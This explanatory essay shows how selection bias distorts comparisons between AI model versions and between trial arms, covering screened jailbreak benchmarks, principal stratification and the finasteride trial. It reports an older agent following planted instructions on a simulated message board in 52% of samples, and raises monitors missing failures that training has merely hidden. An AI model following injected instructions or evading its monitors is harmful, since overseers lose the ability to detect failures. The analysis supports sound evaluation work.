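| Failed 10 of 10 | 100% | 85% | 47.5% | 15 | 37.5 |

A developer might require ten failures in a row to screen out flukes. This makes the set more repeatable, raising the older version's failure rate on fresh responses from 40% to 85%. But the remaining prompts are those the older version fails most reliably, so the newer version's false advantage in a fresh comparison grows from 15 points to 37.5.

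### Filtering benchmarks against one model

Researchers encountered this problem before today's safety benchmarks existed. By 2021, language models were outscoring people on some standard tests, and test-makers had begun to remove questions that a chosen model, called the adversary, answered correctly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, checked whether this put the adversary at a disadvantage.

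The study used 18 models and four English datasets. A partly trained copy of the adversary model turned each question into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the training data, then tried to predict the answer from those numbers. If enough of them got a question right, the researchers removed it as easy. After several rounds, they scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

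The filter made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. A model also nearly always fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used its own base (the pretrained network from which it was made). The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

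This is good evidence for the weak-spot effect in particular. Phang and colleagues trained the models they scored separately from the copies they used for filtering, so a copy's chance failures could not carry over to the scored models. The copies and the scored models did share a base. Successive versions of a product may also share a base, and would then share some of the penalty, but the version whose failures determined the prompt set should still bear more of it.

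The rankings also changed with the choice of adversary, even among models that did not share the adversary's base model. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models at all, or that a few answers may be enough to change the rankings because most scores fall between 35% and 45%. They also found that the filter kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. A screen for safety failures probably also collects borderline answers that another grader would have passed.

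People can do the filtering too. For the ANLI dataset, paid writers interacted with a model and tried to write questions it would answer wrongly. In the last two of three rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. A version of RoBERTa-Large trained on ordinary data later scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from this because so few such datasets were available, but they advised against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to filter its questions. Comparisons of model versions often do this, because the older version is used both to select the prompts and as the baseline.

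### Safety tests built on earlier models' behaviour

OpenAI's static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra has the same structure as ANLI, except that attacker models replaced the paid writers and targeted earlier GPT models. The attacks covered biological, violent and cybersecurity harms, and Astra refused them more often than its predecessors did. OpenAI attributes this to robustness training, which may well be right, but a model that was no more robust overall, and was only vulnerable to different attacks, would also have refused these attacks more often than its predecessors.

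Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This guards against the possibility that Astra had only learned to recognise the style of the attacks it trained on. It does not address the screening problem, because the held-out prompts were also selected for the older version's failures rather than Astra's, which still gives Astra an advantage.

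OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test is fairer in this respect because its attackers read the tested model's answers and change tactics, so each version faces attacks fitted to its own weaknesses. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which makes it much less likely that the static result comes purely from how OpenAI chose the prompts. However, it does not show how much of the static gap is real.

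A developer can also screen without a pool of prompts by adjusting a single scenario until a model misbehaves. OpenAI tested whether agents would follow improper instructions left on a simulated message board, in an evaluation it had "deliberately designed and repeatedly revised" to bring out such behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI does not say which model it tested the revisions on. If it was Sol, the revisions screened for the older version's failures, and part of the 52-point gap could be due to the scenario being fitted to Sol.

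Users can also do the screening, as in GPT-5.5's factuality test, which used conversations that users had flagged. How to interpret GPT-5.5's 3% drop in responses with an error depends on which models made the flagged errors. If many of the flags came from GPT-5.4's users, the test favoured GPT-5.5, and a 3% gain is not impressive. If most came from users of much older models, any bias between these two versions is probably small. OpenAI identifies the models only as "prior models".

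For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a second measure to this test: whether the model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. Used alone, this measure would have the same problem as the 50/50/50 example, but at the level of single claims, because a model that replaced every flagged error with a new one would get a perfect score. The original measure would count those new errors because it counts any error in the response. Astra improved on both measures, so it did not just swap old errors for new ones in these conversations. The test does not cover conversations that no user flagged.

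Screens can also keep prompts because earlier models handled them well. The newer version should then look worse, as in the last row of the 50/50/50 table, because the older version passes every prompt in the set. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of medical ethics, with a screen of this type and then checked it for bias. They started with 3,350 harmful questions and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, had refused to answer. Other models then worked these questions into longer conversations meant to wear down a model's refusals.

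If the screen favoured the five families, their models should score higher than models from other families. Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five families with three others (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). The average scores below are on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest.

| Family | Models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
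| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside the screen | 3 | 6.17 |

The 15 models scored about 1.1 points higher than the outsiders on average, but the difference was not significant in a test that treated each model as one observation (p = 0.30). Gemini and DeepSeek scored below the outsiders even though models from their families were used in the screen. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT models score well because they are safer, not because of the screen.

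That is plausible, but the null result is weak because the test included only three outside models and could have missed a sizeable bias. In a second analysis, repeatedly resampling the models gave a range of 0.03 to 2.11 points for the difference, which just excludes zero. In a third, comparing average scores question by question showed a large and highly significant difference. Liu and colleagues give this last result less weight because thousands of questions make it look more certain than 18 models can justify.

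They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model in both the screen and the final test, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. But Opus 4.1 is a larger model and might have scored higher anyway. The family average implies that the third Claude model, 3.5 Haiku, scored about 8.0, so Sonnet 4 came second of three, much as its size would suggest.

A further check compared scores by who wrote the conversations. After adjusting for each model's general safety and each question's difficulty, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on others. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. So familiarity with the author did not help any of the three families, and it may have hurt Claude models.

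JMedEthicBench also used a lenient screen. A question could stay in the set even if three of the five models had answered it, so no single model family determined the selection. Later rewriting further weakened the link between the screening results and the final questions. A developer who selects prompts based on one older version's behaviour and then uses that version as the baseline should expect a stronger effect than this study could detect.

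## Trial subgroups selected by something the treatment changes

The screens described so far produce one set of prompts that both versions answer. When each version's own outputs decide which of its cases count, the developer compares the versions on different cases. Clinical-trial statisticians know this problem well, because researchers often ask how a drug works in a subgroup defined by what happens during the trial, such as patients who respond early or who develop a disease. If the drug affects who ends up in that subgroup, comparing its members across the trial's two groups can give the wrong answer, even in a perfectly run randomized trial.

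### What randomization protects

Each patient in a trial has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. Only one of them happens. But if the treatment is assigned at random, the treated patients' outcomes are a random sample of everyone's Y(1), and the control patients' outcomes are a random sample of everyone's Y(0). The difference between the two groups' averages therefore estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

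The same reasoning holds when researchers define a subgroup by facts from before the treatment, such as age or a gene mutation. Among patients over 70, for example, chance still decided who got the drug. This is why the comparison stays valid under enrichment, where researchers select patients by a baseline marker.

It fails for subgroups defined by something that happens afterwards. According to *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect* (Magnusson, Schmidli and colleagues, 2018), Yusuf and colleagues drew this distinction in 1991, calling a subgroup "proper" if baseline data define it and "improper" if later data do. In an improper subgroup, the treated members qualified while on the drug and the control members qualified without it, so they may be quite different people.

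The CANTOS trial tested whether canakinumab, an anti-inflammatory drug, prevents heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Researchers wanted to know how much it helped patients whose level of hs-CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, was below a target after three months. The drug can change hs-CRP levels, so it can affect which patients are in this subgroup.

Bornkamp and Bermann (2018), in *Estimating the treatment effect in a subgroup*, explain why two obvious comparisons are biased. Comparing the treated patients who reached the target with everyone on placebo makes the drug look too good, because patients who reach the target probably had less inflammation to begin with. Comparing the same treated patients with only the placebo patients who reached the target makes the drug look too weak, because those who reach it without the drug are probably healthier still.

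To see how large the errors can be, suppose the drug cuts the risk of a cardiovascular event by a quarter in everyone who would reach the target while taking it, and doesn't change the risk for anyone else.

| Would reach the target | Patients per 100 | Risk on placebo | Risk on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| On either treatment | 20 | 4% | 3% |
| Only on the drug | 40 | 10% | 7.5% |
| On neither | 40 | 20% | 20% |

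For the 60 patients who would reach the target on the drug, the average risk falls from 8% to 6%, so the true effect is −2 percentage points. Comparing their 6% with the whole placebo group's 12.8% gives −6.8 points. Comparing it with the 4% among placebo patients who reached the target gives +2 points, which makes the drug look harmful even though it harms nobody. Comparing the whole drug group's 11.6% with the whole placebo group's 12.8% gives the correct average effect of −1.2 points.

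For a better comparison, researchers have to work out which placebo patients would have reached the target on the drug. One of Bornkamp and Bermann's methods estimates from the treated group how baseline characteristics predict reaching the target, then weights each placebo patient by the predicted chance. This works only if the characteristics capture everything that links reaching the target on the drug to the outcome on placebo. A trial in which each patient gets only one treatment can't test that assumption.

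### Sorting patients by what would happen under both treatments

In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification, a general way of thinking about improper subgroups. Course slides from Vanderbilt University Medical Center trace the basic idea to work by Robins in 1986 and to a 1996 paper by Angrist, Imbens and Rubin on patients who do not follow their assigned treatment.

Let S(1) = 1 if a patient would be selected under the treatment, and S(0) = 1 if the same patient would be selected under control. A patient might be selected for reaching a target, going to hospital or getting a diagnosis. Every patient then belongs to one of four groups, called principal strata.

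| | S(0) = 1 | S(0) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **S(1) = 1** | Selected under both (A) | Selected only under treatment (T) |
| **S(1) = 0** | Selected only under control (C) | Selected under neither |

A patient's stratum depends on what would happen under both treatment and control, so assignment to one or the other does not change it. The stratum is in effect a baseline characteristic that nobody can fully see. Comparing treatment with control within a stratum is therefore a proper subgroup comparison and measures a causal effect.

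The naive analysis compares the patients selected under treatment with the patients selected under control:

naive contrast = E[Y(1) | S(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | S(0) = 1]

Here E[ ] means an average, and the vertical bar means "among patients with". Let a, t and c be the shares of all patients who belong to strata A, T and C. The patients selected under treatment are a mixture of A and T, so their average is

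E[Y(1) | S(1) = 1] = E[Y(1) | A] + t/(a + t) × (E[Y(1) | T] − E[Y(1) | A])

The patients selected under control are a mixture of A and C:

E[Y(0) | S(0) = 1] = E[Y(0) | A] + c/(a + c) × (E[Y(0) | C] − E[Y(0) | A])

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

naive contrast = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A]
 + t/(a + t) × (E[Y(1) | T] − E[Y(1) | A])
 − c/(a + c) × (E[Y(0) | C] − E[Y(0) | A])

The first term is the effect of the treatment on patients who would be selected either way. The other two terms depend on which other patients are in each group. Both are zero if the treatment never changes who gets selected, or if the extra patients have the same average outcome as the always-selected patients in their group. Otherwise they can add to the real effect, hide it or outweigh it.

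In the invented trial, a is 20%, t is 40% and c is zero. The effect in the always-selected stratum is 3 − 4 = −1 point. The second term is 2/3 × (7.5 − 3) = +3 points, so the naive contrast is +2 points, as before.

A real trial reveals only the share selected in each group, which is a + t under treatment and a + c under control. It does not reveal a, t and c separately, because each patient shows either S(1) or S(0). Researchers often add an assumption called monotonicity, that the treatment changes patients' selection in one direction only. If nobody is selected only under treatment, t is zero, so a is the share selected in the treated group and c is the difference between the two groups' shares. Data cannot prove this assumption but, as Magnusson and colleagues note, can refute it if the treated group has the larger selected share.

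### Deaths among hospitalized COVID-19 patients

During the pandemic, several research teams compared death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people in hospital with COVID-19. Two American studies found a lower risk of death in vaccinated patients. A Norwegian study found a higher risk, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients. Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues (2025), in *Vaccine Effects on In-hospital COVID-19 Outcomes*, argue that such comparisons are useful for describing hospital patients but do not measure the vaccine's effect on anyone, because vaccination also affects who ends up in hospital.

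Their four strata are "doomed" people, who would go to hospital with or without the vaccine; "protected" people, who would go only without it; "harmed" people, who would go only with it; and "immune" people, who would go in neither case. If nobody is in the harmed stratum, every vaccinated patient in hospital belongs to the doomed stratum, whereas the unvaccinated patients are a mixture of doomed and protected people. If the vaccine prevents 90% of hospital admissions, nine in ten unvaccinated patients belong to the protected stratum.

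In one of the American studies, 10.3% of vaccinated patients and 12.8% of unvaccinated patients died. That looks like a modest benefit, a reduction of 19.5%. The figure is right for the doomed stratum only if doomed and protected people are equally likely to die when they go to hospital unvaccinated. More plausibly, people whom the vaccine cannot keep out of hospital are frailer. Gonçalves and colleagues describe the difference by an odds ratio, β, and show what happens when β is 5. With d for the unvaccinated death rate in the doomed stratum and r for the rate in the protected stratum, the assumptions are

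0.1 × d + 0.9 × r = 0.128

[d/(1 − d)] / [r/(1 − r)] = 5

The solution is d ≈ 36% and r ≈ 10%. On these assumptions, vaccination cuts the death rate in the doomed stratum from about 36% to 10.3%, a reduction of 71.6%. In the formula above, the effect in this always-selected stratum is −26 points, and the protected patients add 23.5 points to the contrast, leaving a visible benefit of only 2.5 points.

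Even the sign of the naive contrast can mislead. If 15% of the vaccinated patients had died instead of 10.3%, the vaccine would have appeared to make hospital patients worse off, but the same calculation, with β still at 5, would give a 59% reduction in deaths in the doomed stratum.

Nobody can measure β, so this method gives a range of answers. It also assumes vaccination was assigned at random, although older and sicker people were often vaccinated first. A figure that counts everyone, in hospital or not, is usually more useful for policy. With 90% fewer admissions and the death rates above, vaccination would prevent about 92% of hospital deaths, and calculating this doesn't require guessing β.

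### The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial

A trial of the drug finasteride shows how hard these problems can be to resolve. Finasteride blocks an enzyme that helps control the activity of testosterone, and doctors already used it to treat enlarged prostates. The trial tested whether it could also prevent prostate cancer. The planners considered using deaths from prostate cancer as the main outcome. According to The Cancer Letter's *20-year follow-up data are in*, that would have required up to 100,000 men and 25 to 30 years, so they counted diagnoses instead.

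Between 1993 and 1997, SWOG, a publicly funded network that runs cancer trials, enrolled 18,882 men in a trial of finasteride (SWOG, *The Final Verdict on Finasteride*, 2019). The men were at least 55 years old and had a normal rectal examination and a low level of PSA, a protein that leaks from the prostate into the blood and tends to rise with cancer. SWOG randomly assigned 9,423 of them to finasteride and 9,459 to placebo for seven years. Each man had a PSA test and a rectal examination every year, and the protocol recommended a biopsy if the examination was abnormal or the PSA level exceeded 4.0 nanograms per millilitre.

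Finasteride lowers PSA whether or not a man has cancer. With the same cut-off for everyone, fewer men on finasteride would have had biopsies, and the drug would have appeared to prevent cancers that had gone undetected. The investigators therefore multiplied PSA readings in the finasteride group by 2.0, and by 2.3 after the fourth year. This lowered the raw reading at which a man on finasteride qualified for a biopsy to 2.0, and later to about 1.7.

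Besides making this adjustment, the investigators offered a biopsy at the end of the seven years to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA level. If every man had accepted, the PSA rule would have affected when doctors found a cancer but not which men had a biopsy.

The trial stopped 15 months early because it had met its main objective. Thompson, Goodman, Tangen and colleagues (2003) reported the results in *The Influence of Finasteride on the Development of Prostate Cancer*. They defined high-grade tumours as those scoring 7 or more on the Gleason scale, which runs from 2 to 10 and rates how abnormal a tumour looks under the microscope. The counts below also draw on Heng and Shaw (2022), *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments*.

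| | Finasteride | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Any prostate cancer, among men analysed | 803 of 4,368 (18.4%) | 1,147 of 4,692 (24.4%) |
| High-grade cancer, among men analysed | 280 of 4,358 (6.4%) | 237 of 4,679 (5.1%) |
| High-grade cancer, among graded cancers | 280 of 757 (37.0%) | 237 of 1,068 (22.2%) |
| High-grade cancer, among all men assigned | 280 of 9,423 (3.0%) | 237 of 9,459 (2.5%) |

Finasteride cut prostate cancer by about a quarter but seemed to increase the dangerous kind. Most of the excess was in the most severe tumours, those with a Gleason score of 8 to 10. SWOG counted 90 of these in the finasteride group and 53 in the placebo group, while tumours with a score of 7 were nearly equal at 190 and 184. The FDA required a warning on the drug's label.

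The largest gap in the table, 37.0% against 22.2%, comes from an improper subgroup. It compares men who got cancer on finasteride with men who got it on placebo. The finasteride group had 477 low-grade cancers and the placebo group had 831, so the high-grade share would have risen even if the drug had no effect on high-grade tumours.

The change in who got cancer can account for at most about 7 points of the 15-point gap, assuming for now that the biopsies were accurate and that finasteride never caused a diagnosis. Under those assumptions, 17.4% of men would have a graded cancer on either treatment, which is the finasteride group's rate, and 22.8% would have one on placebo. About 76% of the placebo group's cancers would therefore belong to men in the always-diagnosed stratum. If all the high-grade cancers were among them, the high-grade share in that stratum on placebo would reach its maximum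 of about 29%, still 8 points below the 37% on finasteride.

The remainder corresponds to the excess in the table's second row (6.4% against 5.1%), which is not calculated by dividing by the number of cancers. Either finasteride caused some high-grade cancers, or the trial was better at finding them in men who took it, or the men missing from the analysis distorted the result.

### How a smaller prostate changed the biopsies

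Lucia, Epstein and colleagues (2007), in *Finasteride and High-Grade Prostate Cancer in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial*, looked for evidence that finasteride had improved the detection of high-grade cancer. A prostate biopsy takes a few thin cores of tissue with a needle. Among men with high-grade biopsies, the median prostate volume at biopsy was 25.1 cubic centimetres on finasteride and 34.4 on placebo. Because finasteride had shrunk the prostate, the same number of cores sampled a larger share of the gland and was more likely to hit a small high-grade area.

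Some men later had their prostates removed, which let pathologists compare the biopsy with the whole organ. Among these men, the biopsy had shown high-grade cancer in 42.7% of the finasteride group and 25.4% of the placebo group. The removed prostates showed it in 46.4% and 38.6%, a gap less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. The biopsies had caught 69.7% of the high-grade cancers in the finasteride group but 50.5% in the placebo group.

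If those detection rates applied to the whole trial, and both groups had the same number of high-grade cancers, biopsies would have found 38% more of them in the finasteride group. The actual excess among the men analysed was about 27%, so better detection could in principle account for all of it. But the detection rates come from men who had surgery, who are another improper subgroup. They chose surgery after a diagnosis that finasteride had already influenced, and only about a quarter of the diagnosed men in each group were in the comparison.

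Other evidence suggested that detection explained the excess. The excess appeared in the first year and did not grow with longer treatment, whereas it probably would have grown if finasteride had been turning cells cancerous. High-grade tumours also tended to be less extensive on finasteride, with cancer in an average of 34% of biopsy cores, compared with 38% on placebo. Lucia and colleagues concluded that doctors had probably found these cancers earlier, though they could not exclude that the drug caused some of them.

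Hormone treatment can make a tumour look more aggressive than it is, but a review by an expert panel ruled out this simpler explanation. The panel examined the most severe tumours without knowing who had taken finasteride, and found changes serious enough to affect grading in 33.3% of the finasteride samples and 32.7% of the placebo samples.

Heng and Shaw stress that randomization does not protect against this kind of error. Even if the groups are perfectly comparable, the measured difference can be wrong when the treatment changes how accurately researchers measure the outcome.

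### The reanalyses

In *Does finasteride affect the severity of prostate cancer?*, Shepherd, Redman and Ankerst (2008) asked whether finasteride makes cancer more severe in men who would get it on either treatment, the always-diagnosed stratum. They noted that the naive comparison could mislead because different kinds of men might get cancer in the two groups, PSA might detect cancer better in men on finasteride, smaller prostates might change the grading, or men might drop out for reasons related to their health.

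To make up for missing results, their method gives extra weight to men who have results and resemble those who don't. This relies on having recorded the characteristics that matter. They then added the corrections one at a time and varied the assumptions behind them, which shows how much the answer depends on each. *Principal Stratum Strategy* (Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues, 2021) says the results cast doubt on the naive finding of more severe cancer.

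A later analysis by Lu, Mehrotra and Shepherd, which Bornkamp and colleagues also describe, represented the selection problem with a single adjustable number, β. Among men who got cancer on placebo, each extra point on the Gleason scale multiplies the odds that a man would also have got cancer on finasteride by exp(β). This β is defined differently from the one in the vaccine example but serves the same purpose. At β = 0, severity on placebo is unrelated to whether finasteride would have prevented the cancer, and the naive comparison is correct. At β = 0.7, the odds roughly double with each point, so finasteride mostly prevents mild cancers. The data cannot determine β, so the analysis reports how the conclusion changes as β varies.

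Redman and colleagues (2008), in *Finasteride does not increase the risk of high-grade prostate cancer*, instead tried to estimate how many high-grade cancers there would be in each whole group if detection had been equal and every man had a result. This avoids the strata but needs a model for what the biopsies missed. With three more months of data than the original report, they obtained the following rates of high-grade cancer.

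| Estimate | Placebo | Finasteride | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 4.8% | 5.8% | 1.21 |
| Adjusted for detection bias | 4.2% | 4.8% | 1.14 (0.96 to 1.35) |
| Using grades from removed prostates | 8.2% | 6.0% | 0.73 (0.56 to 0.96) |

According to *A tale of two trials* (Lacy and Kyprianou, 2014), the second row's model also filled in results for men who had none, using characteristics such as age, family history and treatment group. The model assumes that two men who match on these characteristics have the same chance of cancer, even if only one had a biopsy. The adjusted increase of 14% is compatible with no effect and with an increase of up to 35%.

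The third row reverses the conclusion. Both groups' rates go up, because surgery reveals high-grade cancer that needles missed, but the placebo group's rate goes up more. The estimate rests on 500 men who had surgery. They were not typical, as they tended to be younger and an abnormal test was more likely to have prompted their biopsies. Redman and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured but could not correct for others. In a third analysis, they found that even the relative risk depends heavily on how much better biopsies work in men on finasteride. The 27% reduction is therefore not established, but it shows that the original increase was not robust.

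Several other teams adjusted statistically for prostate size. Lacy and Kyprianou describe one such model, in which Cohen and colleagues found no difference in high-grade cancer after the adjustment. But finasteride itself shrank the prostate by about 24% on average, so a man whose prostate measured 25 cubic centimetres on the drug would have had one of about 33 without it. The adjustment compares him with a placebo patient whose prostate measured 25 without the drug, and the two may differ in their underlying risk of cancer. Adjusting for size can therefore correct the sampling problem in biopsies while introducing a new difference between the groups.

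### The men without a biopsy

None of the reanalyses could recover the missing biopsy results. The planners had expected 60% of the men to have either a cancer diagnosis or a final biopsy, but the published analysis included only 9,060 of the 18,882 men, or 48%. The share was 46.4% in the finasteride group and 49.6% in the placebo group. Early stopping caused part of the shortfall, but many men also declined the final biopsy. Lacy and Kyprianou put the share who declined at 25.4% for finasteride and 22.8% for placebo.

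Offering everyone a biopsy was a good safeguard, but men chose whether to accept it after years of treatment. A small difference between the men who declined in the two groups would be enough to affect the comparison. If high-grade cancer was detectable in 5.1% of the men missing from the placebo analysis and 3.9% of those missing from the finasteride analysis, the rates across all the men in each group would be equal. The trial's data don't show whether this was the case.

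The PSA adjustment was also imperfect. Doctors recommended biopsies for 22.5% of men on finasteride and 24.8% on placebo. Lacy and Kyprianou think this shortfall may have delayed some diagnoses in the finasteride group. They also note that high PSA readings led to fewer biopsies in that group, so a larger proportion followed an abnormal rectal examination, which may have increased the number of high-grade cancers found.

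REDUCE, a trial of the related drug dutasteride, avoided much of this by scheduling biopsies for everyone after two and four years. But the drug affected which men remained for the second round. Men left the trial once they were diagnosed, and more men in the placebo group were diagnosed in the first two years. In the third and fourth years, doctors found 12 tumours with a Gleason score of 8 to 10 in the dutasteride group and one in the placebo group. Some of the tumours found earlier in the placebo group might have become more severe by the fourth year, but the second round didn't count them because those men had already left.

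### What long-term follow-up showed

Later studies of the finasteride trial compared the whole groups. A 2013 update counted diagnoses in all the men, whether or not they had a final biopsy. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Finasteride Reduces the Risk of Low-Grade Prostate Cancer*, 10.5% of the finasteride group and 14.9% of the placebo group had developed prostate cancer. High-grade cancer was still more common with finasteride (3.5% compared with 3.0%). After 15 years, 78.0% of the finasteride group and 78.2% of the placebo group were alive.

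Counting everyone removes the selection problem but not the detection problem, since doctors could still find high-grade cancer more easily in a smaller prostate. Overall survival has a different weakness, because so few of the men died of prostate cancer that even a sizeable change in those deaths would barely affect it.

*Using Medicare Claims to Examine Long-term Prostate Cancer Risk of Finasteride* (Unger et al., 2018) used insurance records to follow diagnoses after the trial. It found 3,244 cases over a median of 16 years, with a 21% lower risk in the finasteride group, according to Medical Xpress (2018). This suggests that the drug prevented many cancers and did not just postpone their diagnosis.

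The most direct evidence on harm came in 2019, when the trial's investigators matched participants to the national register of deaths. SWOG reported that after a median of 18.4 years, 42 men in the finasteride group and 56 in the placebo group had died of prostate cancer. The 18-year death rates from the disease were 0.43% and 0.60%, according to The ASCO Post's *Long-Term Effects of Finasteride vs Placebo on Prostate Cancer Mortality*.

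Whether a man dies of prostate cancer does not depend on how many needle cores hit the tumour, and the comparison of deaths includes everyone who was randomly assigned. If finasteride had caused many lethal cancers, there should have been more deaths in the group that took it. With only 98 deaths, though, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from a 50% reduction in deaths to a 12% increase. The results make a large harm very unlikely but do not rule out a small one, and they cannot show whether finasteride caused a few high-grade cancers that doctors then treated successfully. SWOG nevertheless said that the results eliminate the early concerns. The FDA's warning was still on the label at the time.

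### The objection that nobody can identify the strata

Some statisticians doubt that principal strata are of much practical use. Even after the trial, neither a doctor who prescribes finasteride nor anyone else can tell whether a patient would get cancer whichever treatment they took. So an effect in the always-diagnosed stratum applies to people who cannot be identified, and estimating it requires assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Gonçalves and colleagues concede that the people in the stratum cannot be identified in their own vaccine analysis.

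Bornkamp and colleagues reply that the naive analysis also relies on unstated assumptions. One way to justify it is to assume that the treatment never changes who gets selected. The main result of the finasteride trial contradicts that assumption, because the drug prevented a quarter of the cancers. When analysts state which effect they are estimating, readers can at least judge whether the assumptions fit.

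Questions about such subgroups also come up in practice. In EXPAND, a trial of the multiple sclerosis drug siponimod, regulators needed to know whether the drug slowed the worsening of disability in patients who had no relapses. Siponimod cut the rate of relapses by about half, so the relapse-free patients in the two groups were not comparable. Magnusson and colleagues estimated the effect in patients who would have stayed free of relapses on either treatment. International guidance on drug trials now lists this method, the principal stratum approach, among its five strategies for handling events that occur after treatment begins.

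The lack of identification matters more when the treatment moves more people into or out of the selected group. Suppose 90% of patients would stay relapse-free on siponimod and 80% on placebo, and that the drug never causes a relapse. Then for every eight relapse-free patients on siponimod who would also be relapse-free on placebo, one is relapse-free only because of the drug. The unknown disability rate in that smaller group can shift the estimated rate for the larger group by at most 12.5 percentage points. In the finasteride trial, the ratio is about three to one, and the high-grade share on placebo could lie anywhere from 0% to 29%. In the vaccine example, the ratio is one to nine, and the data alone barely constrain estimates for the doomed stratum.

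Such a range may be too wide to settle a question, but it shows how much a confident answer depends on assumptions. Researchers can narrow the range by recording, before treatment starts, characteristics that predict who will be selected. Bornkamp and colleagues also suggest crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. Crossover trials are impossible when the outcome is cancer or death, but a developer can easily give the same prompt to two versions of a model.

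## Counting only the cases that each version's outputs select

A developer can give both versions the same prompts and still compare different cases. This happens if it grades only the outputs that a monitoring tool flagged, only the answers that weren't refusals, or only the transcripts in which the model did not say it was being tested. Each version's outputs then determine which of its cases count, much as finasteride affected which men got a cancer diagnosis.

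### Flagged outputs

Suppose each version answers the same 10,000 prompts once. A monitor flags suspicious outputs, and human reviewers decide which flagged outputs are severe failures. Assume for now that the monitor never misses a severe failure.

| Which outputs the monitor flags | Prompts | Severe failures, older | Severe failures, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions' | 250 | 160 | 130 |
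| Only the older version's | 750 | 40 | 0 |
| Only the newer version's | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Neither version's | 8,950 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 150 |

The same counts support three comparisons.

| Severe failures as a share of | Older | Newer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version's own flagged outputs | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | +30 |
| Prompts flagged under both versions | 160 of 250 (64%) | 130 of 250 (52%) | −12 |
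| All prompts | 200 of 10,000 (2.0%) | 150 of 10,000 (1.5%) | −0.5 |

The newer version produces a quarter fewer severe failures, but the number of milder flagged outputs fell much further, from 800 to 150. Severe failures therefore make up a larger share of its flagged outputs, and a reviewer who sees only those outputs would think that the newer version had become far more dangerous.

The severe failure rate across all prompts is the share of outputs that are flagged multiplied by the share of flagged outputs that are severe. For the older version that is 10% × 20% = 2.0%, and for the newer one it is 3% × 50% = 1.5%. Reporting only the share of flagged outputs that are severe leaves out the 70% drop in flags, which is most of what the training achieved.

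The formula for trial subgroups shows where the 30 points come from. The change on prompts flagged under both versions is −12 points. Prompts flagged only under the newer version make up a sixth of its flagged outputs and are severe slightly less often than the rest, so they contribute 1/6 × (40 − 52) = −2 points. Just 5.3% of the prompts flagged only under the older version were severe, which lowered that version's severe share. Losing them adds 3/4 × (64 − 5.3) = 44 points, for a total of −12 − 2 + 44 = 30.

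Restricting the comparison to the 250 shared prompts removes this distortion but ignores any new failures on other prompts. Suppose the monitor had flagged 100 prompts, rather than 50, only under the newer version, and 80 of those outputs were severe. The newer version would then have 210 severe failures and the older one 200, yet the severe failure rate on the shared prompts would still fall from 64% to 52%.

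A review team can use the severe share of flagged outputs to see that half of the newer version's flags will need urgent attention, compared with a fifth before. But this share doesn't measure how often the model fails.

### Answers that are not refusals

Grading only non-refusals has the same defect. Suppose the older version answers 800 of 1,000 prompts and 80 of its answers break the policy. After safety training, the newer version answers only 500, and 60 of those answers break the policy. The failure rate among answers rises from 10% to 12%, but the rate across all prompts falls from 8% to 6%. Most of the newer version's extra refusals were on prompts that the older version had answered safely.

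The error can also favour the newer version. Suppose safe-completion training, which replaces flat refusals with whatever help is safe, leads a newer version to answer all 1,000 prompts. If it still breaks the policy on the same 80, its failure rate among answers is 8%. It looks 2 percentage points safer than the older version, although the number of failures has not changed.

Counting every prompt, as OpenAI's not_unsafe metric does, fixes both comparisons, but it gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. To tell whether the newer version has become less useful, a developer needs a separate measure of helpfulness, also calculated over all the prompts.

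### When training removes the flag and leaves the failure

Using all prompts as the denominator does not help if the monitor starts missing failures. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the newer version has no severe failures among its 9,700 unflagged outputs only because the monitor was assumed to be perfect. If the monitor had missed 50 severe failures, or about one in 194 of those outputs, the two versions would be tied, and if it had missed 60, the newer version would be the more dangerous one. The tables above would be the same in each case.

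In general,

recorded failure rate = true failure rate × share of failures detected

so a recorded rate can halve because the model fails half as often or because the monitor catches half as many of its failures. OpenAI's comparison of flags for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol covered a fixed list of tasks, but it still depends on the monitor being about equally good at catching each model. In the finasteride trial, better detection made the drug look harmful. Here the worry is that worse detection makes the newer version look safe.

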